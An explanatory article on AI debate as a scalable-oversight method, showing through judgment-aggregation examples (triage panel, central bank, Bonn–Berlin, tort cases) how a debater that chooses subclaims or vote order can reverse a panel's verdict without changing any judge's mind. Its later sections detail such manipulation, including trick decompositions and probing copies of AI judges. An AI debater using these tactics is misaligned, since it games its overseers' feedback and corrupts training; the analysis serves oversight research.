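# Debaters choosing how a contested question is decomposed into subclaims

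## Panels, subclaims and three ways to reach a verdict

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, decides which side wins. Developers would use the verdicts mainly in training, where the winning system earns a reward. If honest argument wins often enough, the systems should learn to argue honestly. Researchers class debate as a form of scalable oversight, which means giving dependable feedback to systems that know more than their supervisors. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) counts debate among the most promising candidates.

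Many contested questions are too large to judge at once, so the debaters or the debate's designers break them into smaller statements that a judge can rule on. This is mostly a convenience when there is a single judge with consistent opinions, but when several judges disagree, the verdict can depend on which statements they vote on and in what order, even if no judge changes their mind. This can happen with as few as three judges and two statements.

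### From a large question to one that a judge can assess

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sets out the basic game, which is zero-sum. Two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.

Their example is the question of where to go on vacation. One agent answers Alaska and its opponent answers Bali, which sounds warmer. The Alaska agent objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali agent replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one agent resigns because it no longer believes another statement could change the judge's mind. The possible arguments form a huge tree, and the agents follow one branch down to a point the judge can assess, rather than listing everything there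 is to know about Alaska and Bali. An agent that abandons its branch halfway, for example by suddenly proposing Hawaii, loses.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this narrowing with a mathematical example. Suppose the question is how many prime numbers lie below some enormous number x. One agent, Alice, states the total and how many of those primes lie below x/2. If her total is wrong, either her count for the lower half or the count she implies for the upper half must also be wrong. Her opponent, Bob, names the half he disputes, Alice splits that half again, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests for primality. The judge could not have counted all the primes, but can settle the dispute with some addition and subtraction and one easy check. Later formal versions build the splitting into the rules. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*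 (2025), for example, describes recursive debates in which the debaters decompose a complex problem into simpler subproblems.

The method rests on the claim that in such a game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as a claim to be tested in each setting, and the tests so far give it moderate support. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream and half with skeptical views on COVID-19, to judge factual claims about the disease. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy, the usual baseline, in which a single AI advisor argues for an assigned answer.

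Results are more mixed when the judge is an AI model. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that on code and logic tasks, debate beat consultancy for three of five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge and made no difference for the other two. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's points instead of merely summarizing them. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found that human judges improved from 41.3% to 57.6%, while AI judges improved in some settings and got worse in others.

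All three experiments used questions with known answers, because accuracy can't be measured without them. Carro and colleagues note that experimenters have mostly avoided politically polarized topics, on which people hold the strongest prior beliefs, because these topics often have no objective ground truth.

### Why a contested question may call for a panel

From here on, a contested question is a yes-or-no question on which informed judges disagree and have no agreed way to check the answer. One example is whether a hospital system treats patients fairly enough to deserve approval. Asking how many primes are below x doesn't qualify, because there is an agreed way to check the answer.

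If one judge decides a contested question, the choice of judge nearly determines the answer. Courts give some idea of how much judges can differ. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) fits simple models to individual judges' decisions and finds that each model predicts much less accurately on cases decided by other judges. The study puts disagreement between one pair of judges at 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or younger.

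The obvious response is to use a panel (several judges, human or AI, whose votes combine into one verdict), and there are two arguments for it. The first is that a panel reduces error. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda on the weaknesses of human supervision, lists ways a human judge can go wrong, including idiosyncratic priors, limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots, and suggests pooling several raters' responses so that their mistakes partly cancel. This argument assumes, as the agenda openly does, that each output has a true quality that someone could in theory know. On a contested question that assumption may be false, and even if it is true, nobody can use it to settle the dispute. The second argument, from representation, still applies. If informed people disagree, a verdict that reflects the spread of their opinions has a better claim to acceptance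 than one that reflects the opinion of whichever person happened to be the judge.

Evidence on panels in debate is recent and concerns the argument from error. Carro and colleagues note that earlier debate experiments used a single judge per debate. When they combined their human participants' judgments by majority vote, group accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the judge's stated confidence gave 65.3%. These figures come from re-counting individual judgments already made, so they show the effect of voting, not how a panel would behave if its members sat together. In separate sessions where participants discussed the debate afterwards, the discussion added no measurable benefit. Increasing the number of AI judges from three to seven brought no significant gain.

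A likely reason is that AI judges tend to make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measures how much errors overlap in juries made up of copies of one model, on a scale from 0 (independent errors) to 1 (identical errors). On one benchmark, the values for the Qwen3 models ranged from 0.944 to 0.972. Errors were still not independent when juries mixed models from different families. A panel of seven such judges may provide little more than one opinion, which makes it a poor sample of informed disagreement.

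In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, each panel voted only on which of two opposing statements was correct. A panel that rules on several connected statements faces a further difficulty, even if every judge is careful, honest and independent of the others.

### Three judges and a triage system

Suppose that a city must decide whether to allow an AI triage system, software that ranks arriving patients by urgency, in its hospitals. Two AI debaters argue the matter before a panel of three. Call the original question C, for conclusion: the city should allow the system. By the end of the debate all three judges agree on what C depends on. It holds exactly if two other statements both hold:

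- P: the system shortens waiting enough to matter.
- Q: its errors fall fairly across patients.

C is true if and only if P and Q are both true, which in logical notation is C ↔ (P ∧ Q). P and Q are subclaims, the smaller statements that the question breaks into and that the judges can rule on separately. The subclaims and the rule that joins them to C form a decomposition of the question. The judges accept the decomposition and disagree only about P and Q.

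Judge 1 accepts both subclaims and therefore accepts C. Judge 2 agrees that waiting times will be shorter but thinks the errors fall too heavily on some groups of patients, so rejects C. Judge 3 has no complaint about fairness but thinks the time saved is trivial, so also rejects C.

| | P: shortens waiting enough to matter | Q: errors fall fairly | C: the city should allow it |
|---|---|---|---|
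| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Votes for and against | 2–1 | 2–1 | 1–2 |

Each judge's row is consistent, since judges who accept both P and Q accept C, and judges who reject either one reject C. The bottom row is inconsistent because a majority accepts P and a majority accepts Q, but a majority rejects C, which follows from P and Q.

### Three rules for reaching a verdict

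The city needs one answer, and it can get one from this table in at least three orderly ways. *The theory of judgment aggregation* (List, 2009), an introduction to the study of how groups combine their members' judgments, gives the standard names for the first two.

Under the conclusion-based rule, the panel votes only on C. The judges may reason from P and Q in private, but nobody counts their views on either. C fails 1 to 2, so the city keeps the system out.

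Under the premise-based rule, the judges vote separately on P and Q, but not on C. The majority result on each becomes the panel's position, and the answer to C follows by logic. P and Q are premises here, meaning subclaims whose verdicts are used to derive the conclusion. Both pass by 2 to 1, so C holds and the city allows the system. If either had failed, C would have failed too.

The sequential priority rule comes from List (2002), in *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions*, who calls such processes "priority-to-the-past" and proves when their results depend on the order of the propositions. It covers premises and conclusion alike:

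1. Put P, Q and C in some order.
2. Take the next statement on the list, and check whether the panel's earlier decisions, together with the agreed link C ↔ (P ∧ Q), already force an answer to it.
3. If they do, record that answer, whatever the majority thinks of the statement. If they do not, hold a majority vote and record the result.
4. Return to step 2 until the list runs out.

If the panel decides P, then Q, then C, it accepts P and Q by vote. These decisions force C, and the system goes into the hospitals even though two of the three judges object. If the panel instead starts with C, it rejects C by 2 to 1. Rejecting C does not settle P, so if P comes next, the panel votes on it and accepts it. With P true and C false, Q must be false, so the panel records that the system's errors fall unfairly, although two of its three members believe the opposite.

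Each of these rules either overrules a majority on some statement or leaves that statement out of the vote. A panel that uses the conclusion-based rule respects the majority on the outcome, but it would struggle to explain its refusal to the hospitals, because most of its members think waiting times will improve and most think the errors are fair. The premise-based rule produces a verdict with reasons, but most of the panel believes that verdict is wrong. The sequential priority rule always yields a consistent record, but it does so by overruling the majority on the last statement voted on. Voting on all three statements and publishing the tallies does not avoid the need to choose which majority to overrule, because the city would then have it on record that the system saves enough time, that it treats patients fairly, that these two facts are enough to allow it, and that it should not be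 allowed.

In AI debate, the choice of rule also affects training. With the same arguments and judges, the conclusion-based rule rewards the debater who opposed the system, while the premise-based rule rewards the debater who supported it.

### From courts to groups in general

Legal scholars found the puzzle in courts where several judges sit together. Kornhauser and Sager (1986), writing about appeal courts, complained that theories of adjudication neither explained nor considered the fact that these judges decide as a group. The standard example, which List credits to them, is a contract case in which a defendant is liable exactly if the contract forbade a certain action and the defendant took it. Three judges split on these two issues just as the triage panel splits on P and Q, so the court finds the defendant not liable if it counts votes on liability, but liable if it counts votes issue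 by issue. In a similar vote table in Kornhauser and Sager (2004), in *The Many as One*, the cell for the court's overall view of liability contains both answers, "Y / N". Kornhauser named the problem the doctrinal paradox in 1992, though List reports that Vacca had given a similar example in 1921.

Kornhauser and Sager thought no single way of counting votes was always right. In *The One and the Many* (1993), they objected to courts choosing a voting method without deliberating about it, and proposed that judges hold a "metavote" on the method. Before the metavote, the judges would discuss questions such as whether the outcome or the reasons for it matter more in the case at hand, and whether the issues are independent of each other.

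Around 2001 the philosopher Philip Pettit, and then List and Pettit together, recast the paradox as a problem for groups of any kind and called it the discursive dilemma. It can arise whenever majorities of consistent people accept statements that contradict each other when taken together, even without a legal doctrine or a division into premises and conclusion. Any two of the triage panel's majority positions (accept P, accept Q, reject C) are compatible, but all three together are not. This is possible because the majorities consist of different people. Judges 1 and 2 accept P, judges 1 and 3 accept Q, and only judge 1 accepts both. A bigger panel doesn't prevent the problem, since List's own illustration divides a group of unstated size into thirds, which vote in the same pattern.

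Kornhauser and Sager could leave the choice of method to judges with no stake in which party wins, but in an AI debate the choice may fall to the debaters, who want to win. An agenda setter is whoever chooses the agenda, meaning the set of propositions the panel votes on, or the order of the votes. The triage case shows that these are two distinct powers. Whoever chooses the premises determines whether the panel votes on P and Q, on C alone, or on some other set of subclaims that the question could equally well be broken into. Under the sequential priority rule, whoever chooses the order determines which majorities bind and which yield. A debater who wants the triage system approved should therefore press for votes on waiting times and fairness before the vote on approval, and its opponent should press for the approval vote first. Either debater could get the verdict it wants this way without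 changing any judge's mind.

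## How the choice of premises can reverse a verdict

The triage question had two obvious parts, but many contested questions have none, so somebody has to supply them. *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation* (Dietrich, 2016) gives an example in which the chair of a central bank does this. The bank's board has three members and settles every proposition by majority vote. The chair wants the board to conclude that prices will rise, but he knows that two of the three members think they won't. He therefore replaces "prices will rise" on the agenda with two other propositions, "GDP will grow" and "growth implies inflation" (if GDP grows, prices will rise).

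| | GDP will grow | Growth implies inflation | Prices will rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Member 3 | Yes | No | No |
| Votes for and against | 2–1 | 2–1 | 1–2 |

Member 2 expects neither growth nor inflation, but agrees that growth would push prices up. Member 3 expects growth without inflation and so rejects the link between them. Both new propositions pass, and together they entail that prices will rise, which members 2 and 3 both deny. The votes follow the same pattern as on the triage panel, but here nobody considered growth part of the original question. The chair found a statement his two opponents disagreed about and built the premises around it.

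Dietrich leaves the chair's motive open. The chair may sincerely believe that inflation is coming, or may want higher interest rates and know that the board will raise them only if it sees a risk of inflation. A debater rewarded for winning has the second kind of motive, whether or not its side is true.

If the board had rejected growth and accepted the link, the chair's plan would have settled nothing about prices, since prices can rise in an economy that isn't growing. Dietrich (2006), in *Judgment aggregation*, avoids this problem in a parallel example, where a cabinet splits into three equal camps over whether it can afford a budget deficit and whether it should spend more on education. A one-way link (if we can afford a deficit, we should spend more) may leave the education question undecided, while a two-way link (we should spend more if and only if we can afford a deficit) always decides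 it. On the cabinet's actual views, the two-way link still produces the answer that two thirds of the ministers reject. The same change works for the bank's board. Members 1 and 2 accept that prices will rise if and only if GDP grows, member 3 does not, and the board again concludes that prices will rise.

### Bonn or Berlin

The bank's chair replaced a question with a pair of premises, but a verdict can also change when someone replaces one pair of premises with an equivalent pair. In *Decision framing in judgment aggregation* (2008), Cariani, Pauly and Snyder start from the German parliament's 1991 debate over moving from Bonn to Berlin. They imagine a committee of three that must decide whether parliament and government should both move, given that each institution has to sit in one of the two cities.

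| | Parliament moves | Government moves | Both in the same city | Both move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | No | No |
| Votes for and against | 2–1 | 2–1 | 1–2 | 1–2 |

If the committee applies the premise-based rule to "parliament moves" and "government moves", both premises pass, so both institutions go to Berlin. It could instead vote on "parliament moves" and "both in the same city". These premises are also jointly necessary and sufficient for moving both, because if parliament goes to Berlin and the two stay together, the government must go too. But the motion to keep them together fails, so the committee rejects moving both. The real parliament did consider a motion against separating the two institutions.

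Cariani and colleagues list a third pair that seems just as good, "government moves" and "both in the same city". If one works out the full plan that each pair produces, and not only the yes or no on the double move, the committee's three members turn out to get one plan each:

| Premises on the ballot | Result | Plan that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament moves; government moves | Both pass | Both move, as member 1 wants |
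| Parliament moves; both in the same city | Pass; fail | Only parliament moves, as member 2 wants |
| Government moves; both in the same city | Pass; fail | Only the government moves, as member 3 wants |

So whoever chooses the pair also chooses which member prevails.

A group can't settle the choice of premises just by voting on the basic propositions and deriving the compound ones, because which propositions seem basic depends on where one starts. "Both in the same city" looks compound if one starts from the location of each institution, but if one starts from where parliament sits and whether the two stay together, the government's location is the derived fact. Cariani and colleagues see no reason to expect every decision problem to have a privileged formulation. They accept that a group can sometimes agree on its premises. When it can't, and nobody has the authority to impose a choice,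 it has to argue about the premises first, and they find it unclear what that argument would be about. In an AI debate, the same two opponents would have that argument, each with a stake in the result.

### How many dissenters a decomposition can outvote

Simple counting shows how much the choice of premises can affect a verdict. Suppose d of the n judges on a panel reject the conclusion C, where n is odd so that there are no ties. A debater splits C into m premises that are jointly necessary and sufficient for it, so C ↔ (P₁ ∧ P₂ ∧ … ∧ Pₘ).

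1. A premise passes if more than half the judges accept it. It can therefore lose at most (n − 1)/2 votes and still pass.
2. If all m premises pass, the panel has cast at most m(n − 1)/2 votes against premises in total.
3. A consistent judge who rejects C must reject at least one premise, because accepting them all would commit the judge to C. The d dissenters therefore cast at least d votes against premises.
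4. All the premises can pass, then, only if d ≤ m(n − 1)/2.

A reversal requires meeting this limit, but the dissenters' objections must also be spread out so that no premise loses more than (n − 1)/2 votes. The debater does best when every dissenter objects to exactly one premise and the objections are divided evenly among the premises.

With two premises the limit is n − 1, so one judge who accepts C can be enough. The triage panel is the smallest example, and the lone supporter looks lonelier on a panel of five:

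| | P | Q | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 4 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 5 | Yes | No | No |
| Votes for and against | 3–2 | 3–2 | 1–4 |

With three premises the limit is 3(n − 1)/2, which is at least n for any panel of three or more, so the panel may reach the conclusion even if no member supports it. Nehring (2005) gives an example from tort law in *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*. A defendant owes damages if and only if he had a duty to take care, was negligent, and thereby caused harm.

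| | Duty | Negligence | Causation | Damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Votes for and against | 2–1 | 2–1 | 2–1 | 0–3 |

Every judge thinks that the defendant owes nothing, and a panel that votes on the premises makes him pay.

Nehring finds the ordinary dilemma less troubling than overruling a unanimous panel. If a group takes account of its reasons, he argues, it's not very surprising that it sometimes decides differently than it would have without them. In his view, the objection to overruling a unanimous panel depends on what its members share. The case for respecting their agreement is strong if they share an interest in the outcome, like voters choosing a policy they will live under, but weak if they share responsibility for deciding well, as judges do. A panel in an AI debate looks closer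 to a court than to an electorate, so on Nehring's distinction a unanimous "no" on C would not by itself discredit a "yes" derived from the premises. But the premises in his example come from legal doctrine, and the defence would have a stronger complaint if the plaintiff's lawyer had written them.

Each extra premise raises the limit by (n − 1)/2, but dividing the question more finely helps a debater only while the dissenters' objections stay narrow. Let f be the share of the premises that the average dissenter rejects. The dissenters then cast d × f × m votes against premises, and this total must not exceed m(n − 1)/2. The number of premises cancels out, leaving d × f ≤ (n − 1)/2. If all seven judges on a panel reject C, the average judge must reject no more than three sevenths of the premises, however many there are. If the dissenters reject every premise (f = 1), the condition fails as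 soon as they form a majority. Debaters would therefore have little chance of reversing the verdict through their choice of premises on a panel where supporters believe everything good about the triage system and opponents believe everything bad about it.

### Defeating a claim that most judges accept

A debater who opposes C can use the same method by splitting C into alternative grounds, each enough to establish it. *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* (List, 2002) gives the example of a court that has jurisdiction if and only if at least one of two grounds holds.

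| | Ground 1 | Ground 2 | The court has jurisdiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 3 | No | No | No |
| Votes for and against | 1–2 | 1–2 | 2–1 |

Most of the judges believe the court has jurisdiction, but neither ground for jurisdiction has majority support, so under the premise-based rule the court lacks it.

The same counting applies to alternative grounds. Suppose a of the n judges accept C. Each of them must accept at least one ground, and a ground fails if at most (n − 1)/2 judges accept it, so all m grounds can fail only if a ≤ m(n − 1)/2. With two grounds, a claim can therefore fail even if all judges but one accept it, and with three it can fail even if every judge accepts it. This case exactly mirrors that of joint premises because, as List points out, "C if and only if P or Q" is logically equivalent to "not C if and only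 if neither P nor Q", so an opponent who proposes alternative grounds for C is proposing joint premises for its denial.

In the triage debate, the system's supporter would therefore want a list of requirements, while the opponent, facing a panel that leans towards approval, would want a list of possible justifications. Suppose everyone agrees that the system is justified only if it will shorten waiting or free nurses for other work, and that either benefit would be enough. Two judges favour the system, one for each reason. If the panel votes on the two benefits separately, it will reject the system, because only one judge accepts each benefit.

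### How often the dilemma arises by chance

With two joint premises, P and Q, the dilemma in these examples arises among three judges only when one accepts both premises, one accepts only P and one accepts only Q. These views can be assigned to the three judges in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways. Each judge may accept both premises, only P, only Q, or neither, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible assignments in total. If the judges are independent and each is equally likely to hold any of the four views, the probability of the dilemma is 6/64, or about 9%.

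List calculates the same figure and extends the calculation to larger panels. With all four views equally likely, the probability reaches 22% for 11 judges and levels off at 25%. This plateau depends on an exact balance. If 26% of the population accept both premises and 24% accept neither, the probability keeps rising with the size of the panel and tends towards certainty. If slightly fewer than half accept Q, it tends towards zero. Such small imbalances have little effect until panels become very large, but a large imbalance affects even small panels. When almost everyone belongs to one of three equal groups, who accept both premises, only P or only Q, List finds a probability of 22% for three judges, 62% for 11 and 91% for 31.

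He also considers the case where the premises have true answers and the judges are moderately good at finding them. Suppose P and Q are both true, and each judge is right about each premise with a probability above 50% but below about 71% (the square root of one half). As the panel grows, the dilemma becomes almost certain. Majorities get each premise right, but fewer than half of the judges get both right, so most of them wrongly reject C. With ten true premises, judges would have to be more than about 93% accurate on each one to avoid this.

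In these cases the premise-based rule gives the correct answer and a vote on C gives the wrong one. A reversal can therefore be an improvement, which critics of decomposition have to address. The result applies only partly to AI debate, because it assumes that the question has a correct answer, which a contested question may lack, and that a judge's mistakes on P are independent of the same judge's mistakes on Q. List notes that the dilemma cannot occur if a judge is right about P exactly when right about Q. When C is false, a vote on C also does at least as well as a vote on the premises at reaching the right answer, if reaching it for the wrong reasons is acceptable.

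There is little evidence from real votes. List cites a study by Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker of three environmental propositions on the California ballot in 1990. Voters accepted two and rejected the third, but fewer than 6% of the sampled voters endorsed that combination. If the combination had served as the premises for a further conclusion, hardly any voters would have directly supported a "yes" derived from it. The voters faced no such conclusion, so the case shows only that opinions can be spread in the way a reversal requires.

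### Choosing the decomposition after the views are fixed

All of these probabilities assume a fixed decomposition and let the judges' views vary, whereas a debater can vary the decomposition while the judges' views stay fixed. Suppose that two of three judges reject C, and that each of the two is equally likely to reject only P, only Q, or both. Their objections can combine in nine ways, and both premises pass in two of them, so a decomposition picked at random succeeds 22% of the time. A debater who can inspect five decompositions will find at least one that works 72% of the time, and one who can inspect ten will do so 92% of the time. These figures overstate the debater's chances because they treat the dissenters' objections as independent from one decomposition to the next, and a judge who distrusts the triage system will probably distrust it under several descriptions. Even so, the 9%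 figure is a poor estimate of how often a debater who can search will succeed.

*Bundling Attacks in Judgment Aggregation* (Alon, Falik and colleagues, 2013) proves a similar result for a related problem. A chair groups separate issues into bundles, and a committee must approve or reject each bundle whole. Each judge approves a bundle if he or she agrees with the chair on at least half of its issues. If each judge has a one-half probability of agreeing with the chair on each issue, the chair would win about half the issues in separate votes. A chair who knows the votes and chooses the bundles can almost always win all of them, provided there are enough issues. If the probability of agreement is below one half, the chair can almost never win even one issue by bundling, unless the committee is very small compared with the number of issues. Bundling separate issues differs from splitting a single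 claim, so these thresholds don't transfer to debate. But the study shows that choosing how issues are grouped can greatly change the outcome, and that this advantage can disappear if the judges are hostile enough.

### What the debater must know

The debater needs little information about the judges to get C accepted. It must find joint premises for C that would each win a majority, but it does not need to know which judge holds which view, or even how the panel would vote on C. It helps to know that the dissenters disagree about why C is wrong, which the judges' questions or earlier rulings may reveal. If the judges are AI models that the debater can also run, it could test the premises on copies of them.

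A debater who knows nothing about the judges also risks nothing by seeking the favourable decomposition. If a majority accepts C, the same judges accept every premise that C requires, so all the premises pass. With a vote on joint premises, a supporter of C therefore keeps every win that a direct vote would have given, and may gain others. Of the 64 equally likely profiles, C wins a direct vote in 10 and a vote on its premises in 16. The six additional wins are the profiles with a dilemma. By the same reasoning, an opponent of C is never worse off with a vote on alternative grounds than with a direct vote.

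A debater could learn to exploit this in training without understanding any voting theory. If the debaters may choose the decomposition and the panel uses the premise-based rule, supporters who propose requirements will win at least as often as those who ask for a direct vote, so the reward could reinforce proposing requirements even if the debater never plans to exploit the rule.

The guarantee holds only if the judges are consistent and C really requires each premise. The bank's original pair fails the second condition, since inflation doesn't require growth, and a chair who used it could lose a majority that already expected prices to rise. Dietrich's analysis also assumes that members hold the same views whatever is on the agenda. If the wording of a premise changes what judges believe about it, the agenda setter has another way to influence the outcome but can't predict the votes as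 reliably.

### What the judges must accept

Dietrich remarks that a chair who sets the agenda can typically reframe the problem but cannot change the topic altogether, for instance by removing every financial issue from a bank board's agenda, and that the number or complexity of the issues may also be capped. A debater who proposes a decomposition faces a further limit, because the judges must accept that it is valid. In List's tables, the rule that connects the premises to the conclusion has its own column, and every judge votes yes on it. But a judge on the triage panel might say that even a quick and fair system needs the patients' consent. If most of the panel agrees with that judge, P and Q can both pass and C still won't follow.

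This is a serious obstacle on a contested question. People who disagree about whether a system is fair enough to deserve approval often disagree about what fairness requires, and agreeing on a complete list of requirements may be as hard as agreeing on the answer.

Some decompositions, however, are valid by logic alone. For any statement X, C is true exactly if "C or X" and "C or not X" are both true. At the central bank, the premises would be "prices will rise or GDP will grow" and "prices will rise or GDP will not grow". Member 1 accepts both. Member 2, who expects neither growth nor inflation, rejects only the first. Member 3, who expects growth without inflation, rejects only the second. Each premise passes 2 to 1, and no consistent member can dispute that together they entail rising prices. To use this construction, a supporter of C who has at least one judge on its side needs only a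 statement X that splits the dissenters into two camps, neither of which is a majority of the panel.

Most judges would find those two premises peculiar, and they could reasonably object that growth is irrelevant to the question. The opponent's version sounds more natural. It uses the fact that C is also true exactly if "C and X" or "C and not X" is true, which at the bank gives "prices will rise while GDP grows" and "prices will rise while GDP does not grow". Economists routinely distinguish these two situations. If two of three members expect inflation but disagree about growth, the board rejects each proposition 2 to 1 and concludes that prices will not rise. Both constructions would pass a check for logical validity, so judges who want to block them also need grounds for calling a premise irrelevant.

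## How the order of subclaims can reverse a verdict

Debaters and judges who agree on how to break up a question still have to settle what the panel decides first. If the panel votes only on P and Q and derives C afterwards, the order makes no difference. The order can matter if the panel also votes on C and earlier decisions bind later ones, as they do under the sequential priority rule. List set out a formal model of such processes in a 2002 working paper and published it as a journal article in 2004.

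### Dispositions and decision paths

The decision-maker in the model can be a person or a panel. Its initial disposition on a proposition is the answer it would give if it considered that proposition alone. For a panel this can be the majority view, so the triage panel is disposed to accept P, accept Q and reject C. A decision path is the order in which the decision-maker considers the propositions. The decision-maker applies the sequential priority rule along this path, following its initial disposition wherever its earlier decisions leave the answer open.

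List thinks this rule is most plausible where the law demands respect for precedent, where a government would lose credibility by going back on its word, or where reversing a decision would be too burdensome. It also fits cases where the path reflects order of importance rather than order in time. He also mentions the opposite rule, under which the newest disposition stands and the decision-maker revises earlier decisions to fit it. Order would still matter under that rule. If the triage panel voted on C last, its vote against C would stand, and someone would have to choose whether to withdraw P or Q.

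A process is strongly path-dependent if one path leads it to accept a proposition and another leads it to accept the opposite. It is weakly path-dependent if at least two paths give different results, even if one of them leaves a question open. The two notions coincide for a panel with an odd number of members that votes by simple majority, because such a panel always accepts either a statement or its denial. They can differ if the panel requires more than a simple majority. Suppose a panel of five needs four votes to accept a proposition, and C is true exactly when P and Q are both true. Three judges accept both P and Q, one accepts only P and one accepts only Q. P and Q have four votes each, so a panel that starts with them must then accept C. If it starts with C, it finds three votes for and two against, leaves the matter open, and goes on to accept P and Q. No order leads it to reject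 C, so the process is weakly but not strongly path-dependent.

### Six orders for three statements

The triage panel can take P, Q and C in six orders. Its members' views are the same in every row.

| Order | Decided by vote | Forced by earlier decisions | System allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, Q, C | P yes, Q yes | C yes | Yes |
| Q, P, C | Q yes, P yes | C yes | Yes |
| P, C, Q | P yes, C no | Q no | No |
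| C, P, Q | C no, P yes | Q no | No |
| Q, C, P | Q yes, C no | P no | No |
| C, Q, P | C no, Q yes | P no | No |

The panel accepts C only in the two orders that put both premises before it. Peleg and Zamir (2018), in *Judgments aggregation by a sequential majority procedure*, report the same pattern for the contract case from the legal literature. The earlier results always override the majority on the last statement, so the system's opponent only needs the vote on C to come before one of the premises. If the city drew the order at random, the supporter would have a one in three chance of getting C accepted.

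The four refusals also rest on different grounds. If Q comes last, the city records that the system's errors fall unfairly. If P comes last, it records that the system saves too little time. A manufacturer applying again would have to fix a different fault in each case, though two of the three judges think that fault doesn't exist.

### A tax rise that nobody wants

List gives a more striking example, adapted from Pettit. A three-member government must decide whether to spend more on education, health care and defence, and whether to raise taxes. The members all agree that the government can afford any two of the spending increases without a tax rise, but not all three.

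| | Education | Health care | Defence | Raise taxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Votes for and against | 2–1 | 2–1 | 2–1 | 0–3 |

Suppose the government decides on taxes in January, education in February, health care in March and defence in April. It unanimously rejects a tax rise, then accepts spending increases for education and health care. In April a majority wants more for defence, but the earlier decisions have left no money for it, so the government refuses. If the government votes on the three spending increases first, each passes by 2 to 1. The tax rise then follows from them, and the government adopts it even though every member opposes it.

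Here too, the group gives up whichever item comes last. The four items can come in 24 orders. The six that end with taxes produce the tax rise, and the other 18 keep taxes down and refuse whichever spending increase comes last. Defence passes in every order that doesn't end with it, so a member who cares mainly about defence can easily find an order that works.

In Nehring's tort case, a panel also overruled its own unanimous view, but one could blame that on the choice of premises, or defend the choice as legal doctrine. In the government's agenda, only the order of the four items changes.

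### When the order can matter

List's first theorem identifies when an agenda setter has this power. Two paths can lead to opposite answers on a proposition if and only if the decision-maker is initially disposed to accept one consistent set of propositions that implies it and another consistent set that implies its denial. On the triage panel, P, Q and the agreed link together imply C, but the majority also accepts "not C".

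The proof is short, and half of it is a recipe for the agenda setter:

1. Suppose there are two such sets. Put the first set at the head of the path, followed by the disputed proposition. The panel accepts everything in the set and must then accept the proposition. Put the second set at the head instead, and the panel must accept the denial.
2. Suppose, conversely, that some path leads the panel to accept the proposition. Either the panel was disposed to accept it, or it follows from propositions that the panel was disposed to accept and took up earlier. Either way a consistent set of dispositions implies it. The same reasoning applies to a path that leads to the denial, so both sets exist.

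The second half limits what the agenda setter can control. Suppose the triage panel also had to decide whether the system's manual is clear. If that question had no logical connection to P, Q or C, the majority's answer would stand wherever the question came in the order.

For an odd panel voting by majority, List shows that the condition holds exactly when the majority's views are not deductively closed. Views are deductively closed if they include everything that follows logically from them. The triage majority's views are not, because it accepts P and Q without accepting C. If the majority's views are closed, debaters cannot change the verdict by changing the order. Among the 64 equally likely panels counted earlier, the order matters only in the six with a dilemma.

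List notes that an agenda setter needs enough information and computing power to find an order that produces the desired answer. A debate with few subclaims requires little computing power. Ten statements can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, but by List's theorem the setter only needs to find a consistent subset of the panel's ten majority positions that implies the desired answer, and there are 1,024 subsets to check.

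Missing information is more of a hindrance. *Dealing with Incomplete Agents' Preferences and an Uncertain Agenda* (2009) studies a related process, in which a group chooses between options through a series of pairwise votes. When the agenda setter knows only some of the voters' preferences, it is computationally hard to tell whether a given option could win under some agenda and some way of filling in the missing preferences. This hardness describes how the work grows with the size of the problem, so it offers little protection when there are only five subclaims.

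### Why a different way of counting votes doesn't help

List proves that a large class of rules besides majority voting has the same defect. He considers rules that decide each proposition from the votes on that proposition alone, in the same way every time, and that give all judges equal weight. If the agenda contains P, Q and their conjunction, no such rule can both give a complete verdict and avoid path-dependence for every possible panel of consistent judges.

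The theorem builds on an earlier impossibility result by List and Pettit, and the triage panel shows why it holds. P, Q and "not C" each have two votes. A rule that gives judges equal weight and depends only on the votes on each statement must treat these three alike. If it accepts all three, the panel holds that P and Q are true and C is false, which is inconsistent. If it accepts none, a complete verdict must include "not P", "not Q" and C, which is also inconsistent because C requires P. By the first theorem, two paths then lead to opposite answers.

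For a larger odd panel, one can add pairs of judges in which one judge accepts all three statements and the other rejects all three. The tallies stay equal. For an even panel, C and "not C" can receive the same number of votes, so the rule must accept both or neither.

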